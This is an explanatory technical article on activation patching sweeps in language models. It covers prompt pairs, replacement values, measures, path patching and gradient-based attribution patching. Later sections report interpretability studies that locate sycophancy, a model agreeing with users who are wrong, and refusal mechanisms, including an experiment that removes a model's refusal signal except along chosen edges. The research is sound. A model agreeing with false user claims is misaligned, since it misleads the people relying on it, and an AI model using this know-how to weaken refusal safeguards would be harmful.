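# Mass activation patching for locating and editing behaviour in language models

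## What activation patching is and what a sweep measures

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network a behaviour depends on. The experimenter runs the network on one input, saves an internal value, inserts it into a run on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's outputs by its internal computations. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls patching and its offshoots the field's "de facto standard instruments" for assigning causal responsibility to components.

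Each patch tests one component. Researchers usually want to map the whole model, so they repeat the patch for every component of a given type, over many inputs. This could be called "mass activation patching", but researchers seldom use that phrase in papers and usually call it a sweep.

### The parts of a transformer

The models discussed here are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Different models split text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for running patching experiments, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small,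 a 2019 OpenAI model that appears throughout this literature, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Layers add to it and do not overwrite it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the state at one position after layer *l* as

*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *m*(*l*)

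where *a* is the output of the layer's attention and *m* the output of its MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). The attention output is itself a sum over separate attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small and so 144 in all. A head moves information between positions: it assigns a weight to each position and adds up transformed copies of the vectors there. In models that generate text from left to right it can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small.

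After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Normalising the logits gives probabilities, from which the software picks the next token.

An activation is any number or vector that a model computes as it runs, and a component is any part of the model whose activation an experimenter can replace. Each component only adds its output to a running sum, so an experimenter can replace one attention head's output without changing the rest of the sum at that point.

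### One patch in three runs

Lincroft and colleagues explain the procedure with a pair of landmarks.

1. In the source run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". The software keeps a copy of the activations.
2. In the target run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". This is the baseline.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen layer and position the software overwrites the activation with the copy from the source run. Earlier layers compute exactly what they computed before. Later layers carry on from the altered state with no further interference.

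If the third run's output shifts towards "Paris", the replaced activation held enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer. If it stays at "Rome", the relevant information lay elsewhere, or the activation only has an effect together with others. In a demonstration with a Colosseum prompt ending in "the city of", copying the layer-20 residual stream from the position of "Tower" into the same layer of the target run changed the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris".

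The size of the effect is a subtraction. Let *Y* be some measure of the output, most often the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". For a component *M*,

effect(*M*) = *Y*(target prompt, with *M* from the source run) − *Y*(target prompt)

Many papers divide the change in logit difference by the gap between the two unpatched runs, so that 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch to the source answer. Suppose the logit difference is −4 on the Colosseum prompt and +4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, and one patch raises the −4 to +2. The change is 6 and the gap is 8, so the patch scores 0.75.

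Most papers distinguish a clean run, which produces the behaviour under study, from a corrupted run on a matched prompt, which does not. Copying clean values into the corrupted run is called denoising, and tests which values are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted values into the clean run is called noising, and tests which values are necessary for the behaviour. The example above is a denoising experiment if the Eiffel Tower prompt is the clean one.

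Both prompts are in English, name a landmark and call for a place, so computations that respond only to these shared features are the same in both runs, and the patch leaves them unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, contrast this with ablation, which sets an activation to zero and so disrupts whatever the component was contributing, whether to grammar or to geography. Patching is more precise, but it can only pick out components that respond to the difference the experimenter built into the prompts.

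### Reading an activation and replacing it

Researchers can also study activations without changing them, usually by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. This was one reason Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used interventions instead of probes in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

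A probe can recover a value from a unit that has no effect on the network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a toy network that takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. Its three hidden units compute *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. On the input 1, 2, 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers *i* + *j* perfectly, but replacing that unit's value with the one from a run on 4, 5, 6 changes it from 3 to 9 and leaves the output at 6. Patching the second unit from the same run changes the output to 15.

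Geiger and colleagues found something similar in a trained network. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, to judge how two sentences relate logically, then looked for one intermediate quantity, the relation between the sentences' object noun phrases. They could detect it with probes at nearly every location they tried, but when they intervened, it influenced the answer in the expected way at only a few.

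Interventions can also confirm that models use readable information. *Lost with a Map* (2026) studies dialogues in which a later turn replaces an earlier value. Both values remained readable at the places that introduced them, but this did not show whether the models still used those places, so the researchers blocked later positions from attending to them. Across eight models, accuracy on the correct value fell from 47–61% to 20–24%, while blocking other spans of the same length changed it by less than one percentage point. Blocking attention is not patching, but a further experiment came close to it. The researchers replaced the source of one value with its counterpart from a matched dialogue containing a different value, and found that changing the content could redirect the model's later behaviour.

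Neural networks are unusually good subjects for causal experiments. As Vig and colleagues point out, an experimenter can rerun a language model on the same sentence under any intervention. A doctor, by contrast, cannot observe how the same patient would have fared at the same moment on a different drug. The experimenter can therefore measure the effect of a patch on a given pair of prompts directly, but what the effect means and whether it holds for other prompts remain uncertain.

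### From one patch to a sweep

A sweep repeats the patched run, one component at a time. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, gives pseudo-code for the procedure. It runs both prompts once and stores the activations. Then, for each component, it substitutes the clean activation, finishes the run, records the output, and compares it with the two baselines. Researchers then average the effects over many prompt pairs and plot them as a heat map, with layers on one axis and token positions or heads on the other.

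The number of runs depends on how finely one divides the model. For one pair of 15-token prompts, a sweep of GPT-2 small takes 180 patched runs to cover the residual stream at every layer and position, 2,160 to cover every head at every position, and more than half a million to cover every neuron at every position.

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ...", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". The corrupted prompt ends with "Mary gave the bag to" instead, which changes the answer to "John". Nanda patches the residual stream at each layer and position in turn. In the early layers, only patches at the second subject (the name before "gave") restore the clean answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final token and stays there.

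Parts of this map follow from the setup. The second subject is the only token that differs between the runs, so before the first layer the whole effect has to be at that position. The prediction comes from the last position, so after the final layer the whole effect has to be there. Positions before the second subject hold identical values in both runs, so patching them does nothing. The experiment itself shows that, between the first and final layers, the information moves from the second subject to the last position in one fairly sharp step, without passing through the words in between.

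The case also shows why one pair of prompts is too few. GPT-2 small has a fixed bias of about 1 logit towards "John", the more common name, and the logit difference is only about 3. Swapping the roles of the two prompts and averaging the results cancels that bias, and using more pairs reduces the effect of other quirks of wording.

Even with more prompts, the map would show only where the information about the second subject is, not what the model computes with it. Earlier heads might detect that a name has occurred twice and pass that result to the final token, or they might pass on only the name, with the detection happening at the final token. Nanda notes that the map is consistent with either arrangement.

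Names for these techniques vary. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as alternatives. They advise against "causal tracing" because some researchers use it for any clean-to-corrupted patching and others only when the corrupted run is made with random noise. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write that exhaustive patching "requires a sweep". The subtitle of Nanda's post, "Activation Patching At Industrial Scale", is probably the closest phrase to "mass activation patching", although the post introduces attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients instead of running each patch. The methods also vary. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found many variants in use and little consensus on how to choose among them.

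### Origins

The idea behind activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. In a 2001 example from Judea Pearl, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect one through the aspirin. The goal is to measure the two effects separately.

Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to language models in 2020 to measure how much gender bias passes through individual neurons and attention heads. In their illustration, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To find how much of that change passes through a given neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to its value under "man", and measured how far the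 ratio rose. They ran a similar test on each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, using sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and showed the results as a heat map.

Geiger and colleagues started instead with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network might implement. They used interchange interventions to test whether swapping an activation between two inputs changes the output the way swapping the corresponding variable in the algorithm would. For each candidate location, they ran this test on all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples.

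Two papers from 2022 shaped much of the later work. Meng and colleagues added noise to the vectors of the subject in each factual prompt, restored clean states one at a time, and averaged the recovery over 1,000 facts. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues used path patching to study the John-and-Mary task. Path patching lets a patch act only along chosen connections, which separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked backwards from the logits to assemble a circuit of 26 heads.

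### Dependence, storage and editing

A bright cell in a heat map is evidence that the behaviour depends on that activation on these prompts. People often draw two stronger conclusions that don't follow from this: that the component's weights store the relevant fact or skill, and that changing those weights will change the behaviour, ideally without damage elsewhere.

A large patching effect does not show that information is stored at the patched location. The clearest example is before the first layer, where patching in the subject's token vectors flips the answer completely because it turns one prompt into the other. This does not mean that the vector for "Tower" contains the location of the Eiffel Tower. At later layers, a residual-stream patch carries over everything that earlier layers have written, so a large effect means that the information passed through that point. Patching the output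 of a single MLP layer isolates that layer's contribution better, but the output still depends on what the layer received.

Meng and colleagues found large effects in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, hypothesised that those layers store facts, and then tested the hypothesis by writing new facts into the weights there. Later papers have been less careful to separate the measurement from the hypothesis. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, takes the tracing effects as "proving that factual associations are mainly stored in MLPs". *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats tracing results from four models as "storage patterns" and uses them to choose which layers to edit. By contrast, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of sweep as showing where the model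 processes subject information, which is about as much as a sweep can support.

A successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored at the edited location. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the results of a tracing sweep with edit success for each of 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. In most layers, the size of the tracing effect had almost no correlation with how well an edit to that layer worked. Edits to the early-to-middle layers succeeded even for facts that tracing placed elsewhere.

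Hase and colleagues still describe facts as stored in the model, and conclude that knowing where a fact is stored does not show where to edit it. A more modest reading is that tracing detects where information passes during a run and never measured storage. I do not think we can decide between these readings from their correlations.

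## Choosing the prompts, the components and the measure

Before running a sweep, the experimenter has to choose two prompts, the values to insert, the direction of copying, the kind of component and a measure of the output. Each choice can change which components score highly, even when the model and the behaviour stay the same.

### The prompt pair

The difference between the two prompts determines what the sweep locates. Heimersheim and Nanda start from "The Colosseum is in" and vary one thing at a time. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark. Pairing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model represents the language, but may miss the parts that recall locations, because they can do the same work in both runs. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates the parts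 that select the attribute.

Small changes in the wording of a corrupted prompt can change which information patching traces. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, uses the prompt "The number of a's in apple is". One corrupted version replaces "apple" with "ada", and another asks for p's instead of a's. Both change the right answer from 1 to 2, but the first traces information about the word and the second traces information about the requested letter.

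A pair can also change two things at once without the experimenter noticing. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, gave models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Changing the number from above 5 to below 5 makes the condition false and also changes the answer, so a layer with a large effect could be carrying either. They therefore added prompts with the outputs swapped, so that a true condition gives "cat" and a false one gives "dog". In Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, the effect of patching depended on the condition at layers 20 to 22 and on the answer word from layer 23.

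The prompts also need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. Zhang and Nanda could use only 145 pairs of factual prompts that met this condition. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that can generate corrupted prompts automatically, checks token length and whether the answer has changed as intended.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, treat the dataset as part of the definition of a behaviour, because an explanation that holds on one set of prompts may fail on another. They also choose prompts so that the contributions of unwanted components cancel out. For example, when a model is asked which of two animals is bigger, some components favour the more common word. If half the prompts ask which animal is smaller, the contributions of those components cancel in the average.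 Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring with narrow prompt variations, which show what each component tracks, and confirming a finished hypothesis on a wide range of prompts.

### The replacement value

Replacement values can come from a matched prompt. The experimenter can also add random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, as Meng and colleagues did, or replace an activation with zero or its average over many prompts. These alternatives are convenient because they don't require a second prompt for every example.

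Zhang and Nanda compared matched prompts against noise on five tasks, using noise with three times the standard deviation of the token vectors. They counted an attention head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. In the table, "9.1" means head 1 of layer 9, counting from zero. Results for heads use logit difference unless stated otherwise.

| Task and model | Matched prompts compared with noise |
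|---|---|
| Recalling facts, GPT-2 XL | Noise gives a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with matched prompts |
| Arithmetic, GPT-J | For addition and subtraction, matched prompts give the sharper peak, by up to four times; for multiplication the two nearly agree |
| Completing "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year, GPT-2 small | Each method detects five helpful heads, three of them the same; noise also detects three harmful heads |
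| Choosing between two names, GPT-2 small | The methods agree on five helpful heads and noise adds a sixth; with probability or KL divergence, noise also marks head 0.10 as harmful, although earlier work found that it helps |
| Completing Python documentation, a four-layer model | Both detect heads 3.0 and 3.6; noise also detects several heads that matched prompts do not |

Noise can therefore make the important components stand out more clearly in one task and less clearly in another, and Zhang and Nanda could not predict which would happen. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use. In the name task, the heads that copy a name to the output give the right name 0.58 of their attention on average on clean prompts. With a matched prompt, they attend to the other name in the same way. With noise, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and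 0.21 to the other. Restoring the earlier heads that guide this attention recovered the whole logit difference under matched prompts, but only about half of it under noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from one task, but they still recommend matched prompts wherever a suitable pair exists.

Researchers also choose how much noise to add. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can produce the right answer despite the corruption.

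Zero is an arbitrary value for most components, and later layers may rely on a component's usual output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that setting heads to zero gave noisy results, so they used averages over reference prompts instead. An average removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of prompts matters. Every sentence in the name task repeats one name, and an average over such sentences would preserve the fact that a name repeats. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They averaged separately for each sentence template to keep the grammatical role of each position.

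Averages can also be unnatural. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of activations that lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre, where no real activation lies.

Matched prompts reduce this problem but do not remove it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with a two-dimensional example. If natural activations fill a disc of radius *r* centred on the origin, replacing the second coordinate of (*r*, 0) with that of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the disc at a distance of √2 × *r* from the centre. Each coordinate value occurs naturally, but the combination does not. This may do no harm if later layers ignore the difference. It can mislead if the combination activates a pathway that is normally inactive, because the output may then change in the expected direction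 for the wrong reason.

The choice of corruption does not always change the conclusion. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four ways of corrupting protein sequences for a protein model and finds that the choice affects the size of the resulting circuit more than the mechanism it describes. This result covers one task in one model, so it is only weak evidence about other tasks or models.

### Denoising and noising

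Denoising tests whether clean values are sufficient for the behaviour, and noising tests whether they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two methods can pick out different components.

In a simple example, two components, A and B, feed a third, C, which alone affects the output directly. In an AND arrangement, C is active only if both A and B are. In an OR arrangement, either is enough. All three are active in the clean run and inactive in the corrupted run.

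| Arrangement | Direction | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Denoising | No effect | No effect | Restores |
| AND | Noising | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |
| OR | Denoising | Restores | Restores | Restores |
| OR | Noising | No effect | No effect | Breaks |

If C needs both A and B (AND), restoring A alone does not activate C because B is still inactive, but removing either one stops C. Noising therefore finds all three components, while denoising finds only C. If C needs only one of them (OR), restoring A activates C, but removing A alone does nothing because B still works. In this case denoising finds all three and noising finds only C. An experimenter who runs only one direction may conclude that A and B do not matter.

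Both arrangements plausibly occur in transformers. A head that depends on an earlier head's output resembles an AND, and a spare head that can take over from another resembles an OR.

C appears in every row because it comes last. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising flags the head, the neuron and the vectors of both words. Denoising flags only the neuron. The neuron's clean value contains the result of everything before it, so restoring it restores the behaviour while the earlier parts remain corrupted. A successful denoising patch therefore identifies only a cross-section of the circuit, where the relevant information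 comes together.

For an unwanted behaviour, patching in one direction tests whether a state can suppress it, and patching in the other tests whether a state can induce it. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) does both for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. It patches a state from a neutral prompt into a run with a user's opinion to suppress the agreement, and patches in the other direction to induce it. Many papers on unwanted behaviour call the run in which the model answers correctly "clean", so their "denoising" removes the behaviour under study.

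### Components, edges and paths

The kind of component sets the question that each patch answers.

- A residual-stream patch tests whether the relevant information has reached a given position by a given layer, but not which earlier layer wrote it.
- A head patch tests what one head contributes. If the experimenter patches the head at all positions together, the score does not show where in the prompt the head acts.
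- An MLP patch tests the output of a whole layer of neurons at a position.
- A neuron patch tests a single number inside that layer. A behaviour spread over hundreds of neurons may give no neuron a visible effect.
- A dictionary-feature patch tests a direction in the activations that a separate network has learned. The usual such network is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. The patch then depends on how well that network reproduces the original activation.

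Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and moving to smaller components once the relevant layers and positions are clear.

Some researchers patch several layers together. Meng and colleagues restored windows of neighbouring MLP layers, and Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each layer alone and adding up the effects. When they corrupted prompts with noise and measured probability, as in the original work, joint patching gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. Single layers showed only a weak peak. A window can have an effect that none of its layers has alone, so the result applies to the window as a whole and is not evidence about the layer at its centre.

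All of these patches change everything that depends on the component, whereas path patching changes only what one component receives from another. A connection between two components is called an edge, and a path is a chain of edges from the input to the output.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain the method with a network of two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each of which adds its output to the running sum. For an input *x*, the output is

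*f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

The input appears four times in this expression, once for each path to the output. To test whether *f*₁ uses what *f*₀ computes, the experimenter puts the corrupted input into the innermost *f*₀(*x*) and keeps the clean input in the other three places. An ordinary patch on *f*₀ would change both occurrences of *f*₀.

They applied this to induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token earlier. The simplest account is that such a head reads the token it copies directly from that token's own vector. Leaving only that route intact for the copied content explained 64% of the heads' effect on the model's prediction error. Also allowing first-layer heads to pass on information about the same token raised this to 86%. Ordinary head patching would have found the induction heads, but could not have shown how much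 of their input came through each route.

Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look the same in a map of heads. In the first, component A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

### The measure

For a denoising patch, the normalised score takes the same form with any measure *Y*:

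score = (*Y*(patched) − *Y*(corrupted)) / (*Y*(clean) − *Y*(corrupted))

A negative score means the patch moved the output further from the clean answer, and a score above 1 means it overshot. The denominator needs checking because a trivial change produces a large score if the two runs barely differ. Zhang and Nanda found a related problem in an arithmetic study that divided the change in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. That probability was usually tiny with matched prompts, so the division produced an extremely pronounced peak.

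Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for *Y*. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits depend almost linearly on the final sum, so a component that adds 1 to the logit difference adds about 1 regardless of the other components' outputs. The difference is also unaffected by components that raise the logits of both candidate answers equally, such as a head that raises the logits of all names.

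The main weakness of the logit difference is that a patch can score well by damaging the model. The corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that disrupts the model and flattens its output lowers that answer's logit, which counts as recovery. Looking at the two logits separately will often reveal this. As a further safeguard, Thavarasa and Sukumar count a flipped answer only if the two candidate answers together still have at least 30% of the probability.

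Measuring effects by probability distorts their size. Adding 2 to the right answer's logit raises its probability to about 1.5% if it started at 0.2%, but to 73% if it started at 27%, even though the component's contribution is the same. Probability also cannot fall below zero, which hides components that lower the right answer's logit. In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 both lower the logit of the right name. That name had an average probability of only 3% in Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, so no patch could reduce it by more than 3 points. Head 11.10 reduced it by 2.2 points, below the detection threshold of 2.7, although the head was easy to detect with logit difference.

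The measure can also change where a behaviour appears to be. Zhang and Nanda compared MLP effects at the subject's last token with those at its middle tokens, using factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. With matched prompts, the effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large when they measured probability and 1.22 times as large when they measured logit difference. Meng and colleagues, who used probability, had located factual recall at the subject's last token.

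KL divergence measures how far the patched run's probability distribution departs from the clean run's. It increases with any departure, helpful or harmful, and needs no chosen pair of answers because it covers the whole vocabulary. This also means it picks up changes unrelated to the behaviour. Accuracy, by contrast, doesn't change until a patch pushes the answer over a threshold, and the whole change is then attributed to that patch.

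Calculating several measures costs little once the runs are complete, so there is seldom a good reason to report only one.

### A worked example

The John-and-Mary task is known as the indirect-object task. Wang and colleagues used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the other name, and the right name had a mean probability of 49%.

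A matched corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The following numbers are invented, but their scale is close to these averages. In the clean run, the logits are 3.5 for "Mary" and 0 for "John", and in the corrupted run they are swapped. The logit difference is therefore 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run, a gap of 7. All other tokens together have 49% of the probability in both runs, and the patches leave their logits unchanged.

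The experimenter now denoises three heads, one at a time. The table shows the logits after each patch and its normalised score on each of three measures. The KL score is the share of the divergence from the clean run that the patch removes.

| Effect of the patch | "Mary" | "John" | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers "John" | 0 | 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
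| Raises both names, "Mary" more | 1.5 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Lowers "Mary", raises "John" | −1 | 4 | −0.21 | −0.02 | −0.45 |

The patch that lowers "John" raises the logit difference from −3.5 to −1.5. Dividing this change of 2 by 7 gives a score of 0.29, the largest effect by this measure. By probability, the patch that raises both names ranks first, with more than three times the score of the one that lowers "John". By KL divergence, the patch that works against the right answer has the largest effect, though it has a very small effect when measured by probability.

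The choice of corruption also changes how the heads rank. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", logit difference detected five helpful heads, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9. They then kept the second "John" and replaced the two names in the opening clause with unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the helpful heads were 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Only 9.9 appeared in both lists. The first corruption leaves both original names in the prompt, and the sweep mostly finds heads involved in choosing between them. The second removes "Mary" from the prompt altogether, and the sweep finds the heads that copy that name to the output. Either sweep alone would miss much of the circuit.

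### Behaviours without a single answer token

Answers such as "Mary" and "Paris" are single tokens, so their logits are easy to compare. But a model can refuse a request or flatter a user in many ways, so the experimenter has to construct a measure of these behaviours.

One solution is to turn the behaviour into a multiple-choice question. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used science questions with four options. Each question appears in two prompts, one in which the user expresses no view and one in which the user says a wrong option is correct. Both prompts end with the beginning of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token has to be a letter. The measure is the logit of the correct letter minus that of the user's letter. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly without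 the user's opinion and wrongly with it.

This pair still changes two things, the presence of an opinion and the letter the model chooses. A head that selects answers of any kind would score highly even if it had nothing to do with sycophancy. Chen and colleagues therefore made another prompt that swaps the letters of the correct option and a wrong one, so that the correct letter changes but there is no user opinion to agree with. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching the final position had almost no effect on this letter-swap pair before layer 17, whereas the effect on the opinion pair began to rise around layer 12. The heads between these layers that affect the opinion pair are therefore better candidates for carrying the user's opinion than later heads, which affect both pairs.

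*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses a contrast between correct and incorrect answers and reports attention heads involved in both sycophancy and lying. Chen and colleagues object that a contrast between correct and incorrect opinions probably locates heads that track truth rather than what the user thinks. The objection is reasonable, and a sweep on that contrast alone cannot rule it out.

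A multiple-choice format can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, studied anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a numerical estimate. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2% of items showed the expected pull both up and down when each question had two options, compared with 66% when it had nine. They also compared their logit difference, the correct option minus the anchor's option, with the overall shift in the model's estimates, and found correlations from 0.18 to 0.75 across models and anchors. Where the correlation is weakest, a map based on the logit difference may describe little of what is ordinarily called anchoring.

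Researchers can compare free-form answers by their first tokens. Chen and colleagues did this with trivia questions, pairing each correct answer with a plausible wrong one that began differently. Eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same as in the multiple-choice version, which suggests that their result does not depend on the answer letters.

Refusals have no fixed first token, but they tend to start in a few familiar ways. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) uses one list of refusal openers, such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and one of compliance openers, such as "Sure" and "Here". With *z* for a token's logit, the measure is

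*G* = log Σ exp(*z*) over refusal openers − log Σ exp(*z*) over compliance openers

This measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the two token lists' total probabilities. When each list contains one token, it equals the ordinary logit difference.

The word lists have to suit the model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, all 300 recorded refusals began with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I", so the first word separates the two well. It would not do so in a model that often begins compliant answers with "I'd be happy to help". The measure can also mislead if a component writes large values in many directions. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) tests for this by repeating the measurement with 16 pairs of randomly chosen word lists and checking whether the effect on refusal words is larger.

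A measure based on how most refusals begin can still be poor at predicting them. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability that a reply starts with "I can't". About 88% of the refusals in its labelled data start this way, but the measure scores 0.764 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) at ranking prompts by whether the model will refuse.

Counting changed decisions avoids word lists, but it brings back the threshold problem. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) copies single heads' outputs from prompts the model answers into prompts it wrongly refuses. The most effective heads changed the decision in only 3 of 49 cases. The paper concludes that refusal is spread over many components. That may be right, but the count is the same for a head with no effect and a head that moved the model halfway to answering.

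Some behaviours develop over a whole reply. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, measured these by comparing a normal model with a steered one, in which they repeatedly added a fixed vector to the residual stream. The two models' replies soon diverge, so comparing them word by word would be meaningless. They therefore gave both models the same partial reply at each step, recorded each model's most likely next token, and used the logits of those two tokens wherever they differed.

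They also had a classifier label complete replies. In one experiment they removed the refusal signal from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct except along a chosen set of 10,699 edges, and they compared two sets of that size. The first recovered 86% of the token measure of refusal at the end of the prompt and preserved 88% of the model's refusals in generated replies to 64 harmful prompts. The second recovered 71% of the token measure but preserved only 30% of the refusals. Both refusal percentages are relative to the rate with the signal removed everywhere. On the token measure alone, the second set would have looked like a fairly good account of refusal.

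## Running the sweep on a large model

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons, for a total of 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons. An exact sweep over 50 prompt pairs therefore takes 51,200 patched runs for the heads and about 22.9 million for the neurons.

These totals assume each patch covers all token positions at once. Patching each position separately on 20-token prompts multiplies them by 20. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

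Some methods reduce the computation while keeping the patches exact. Layers before the patch compute the same values as in the unpatched run, so researchers can store those values and start each run at the patched layer. This saves about half the computation if the components are spread evenly over the layers. Researchers can also search from coarse to fine, for example by patching each head at all positions together and then splitting only the important heads by position, as Nanda suggests. Kramár and colleagues tested a version that patches fixed blocks of components and then tests the components inside the blocks with the largest effects. Such a search can miss two components in the same block whose effects cancel. Even with these methods, patching every neuron at every position takes too much computation, so researchers usually estimate the effects instead.

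### Estimating every patch from gradients

Attribution patching replaces the patched runs with a calculation. Take the target run, hold everything else fixed, and treat the output measure *Y* as a function *f* of one component's activation. The patch moves that activation from its target value *a* to its source value *a*′, so its exact effect is *f*(*a*′) − *f*(*a*). Close to *a*, a smooth function is nearly a straight line, which gives

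*f*(*a*′) − *f*(*a*) ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) · ∇*f*(*a*)

The gradient ∇*f*(*a*) is a list with one entry for each number in the activation, giving the rate at which *Y* changes as that number increases. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the target prompt and save those activations too.
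3. Run backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, on the target run. One backward pass gives the slope of *Y* with respect to every activation in the model.
4. For each component, multiply the difference between the saved activations by the slopes and add up.

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole calculation takes about as much as four, however many components the model has. Exact patching of every head at every position in GPT-2 XL would take 120,000 runs on a 100-token prompt, and Nanda puts the speed-up at about 30,000 times. In the Llama example, 50 prompt pairs would take the equivalent of 200 forward passes instead of 22.9 million.

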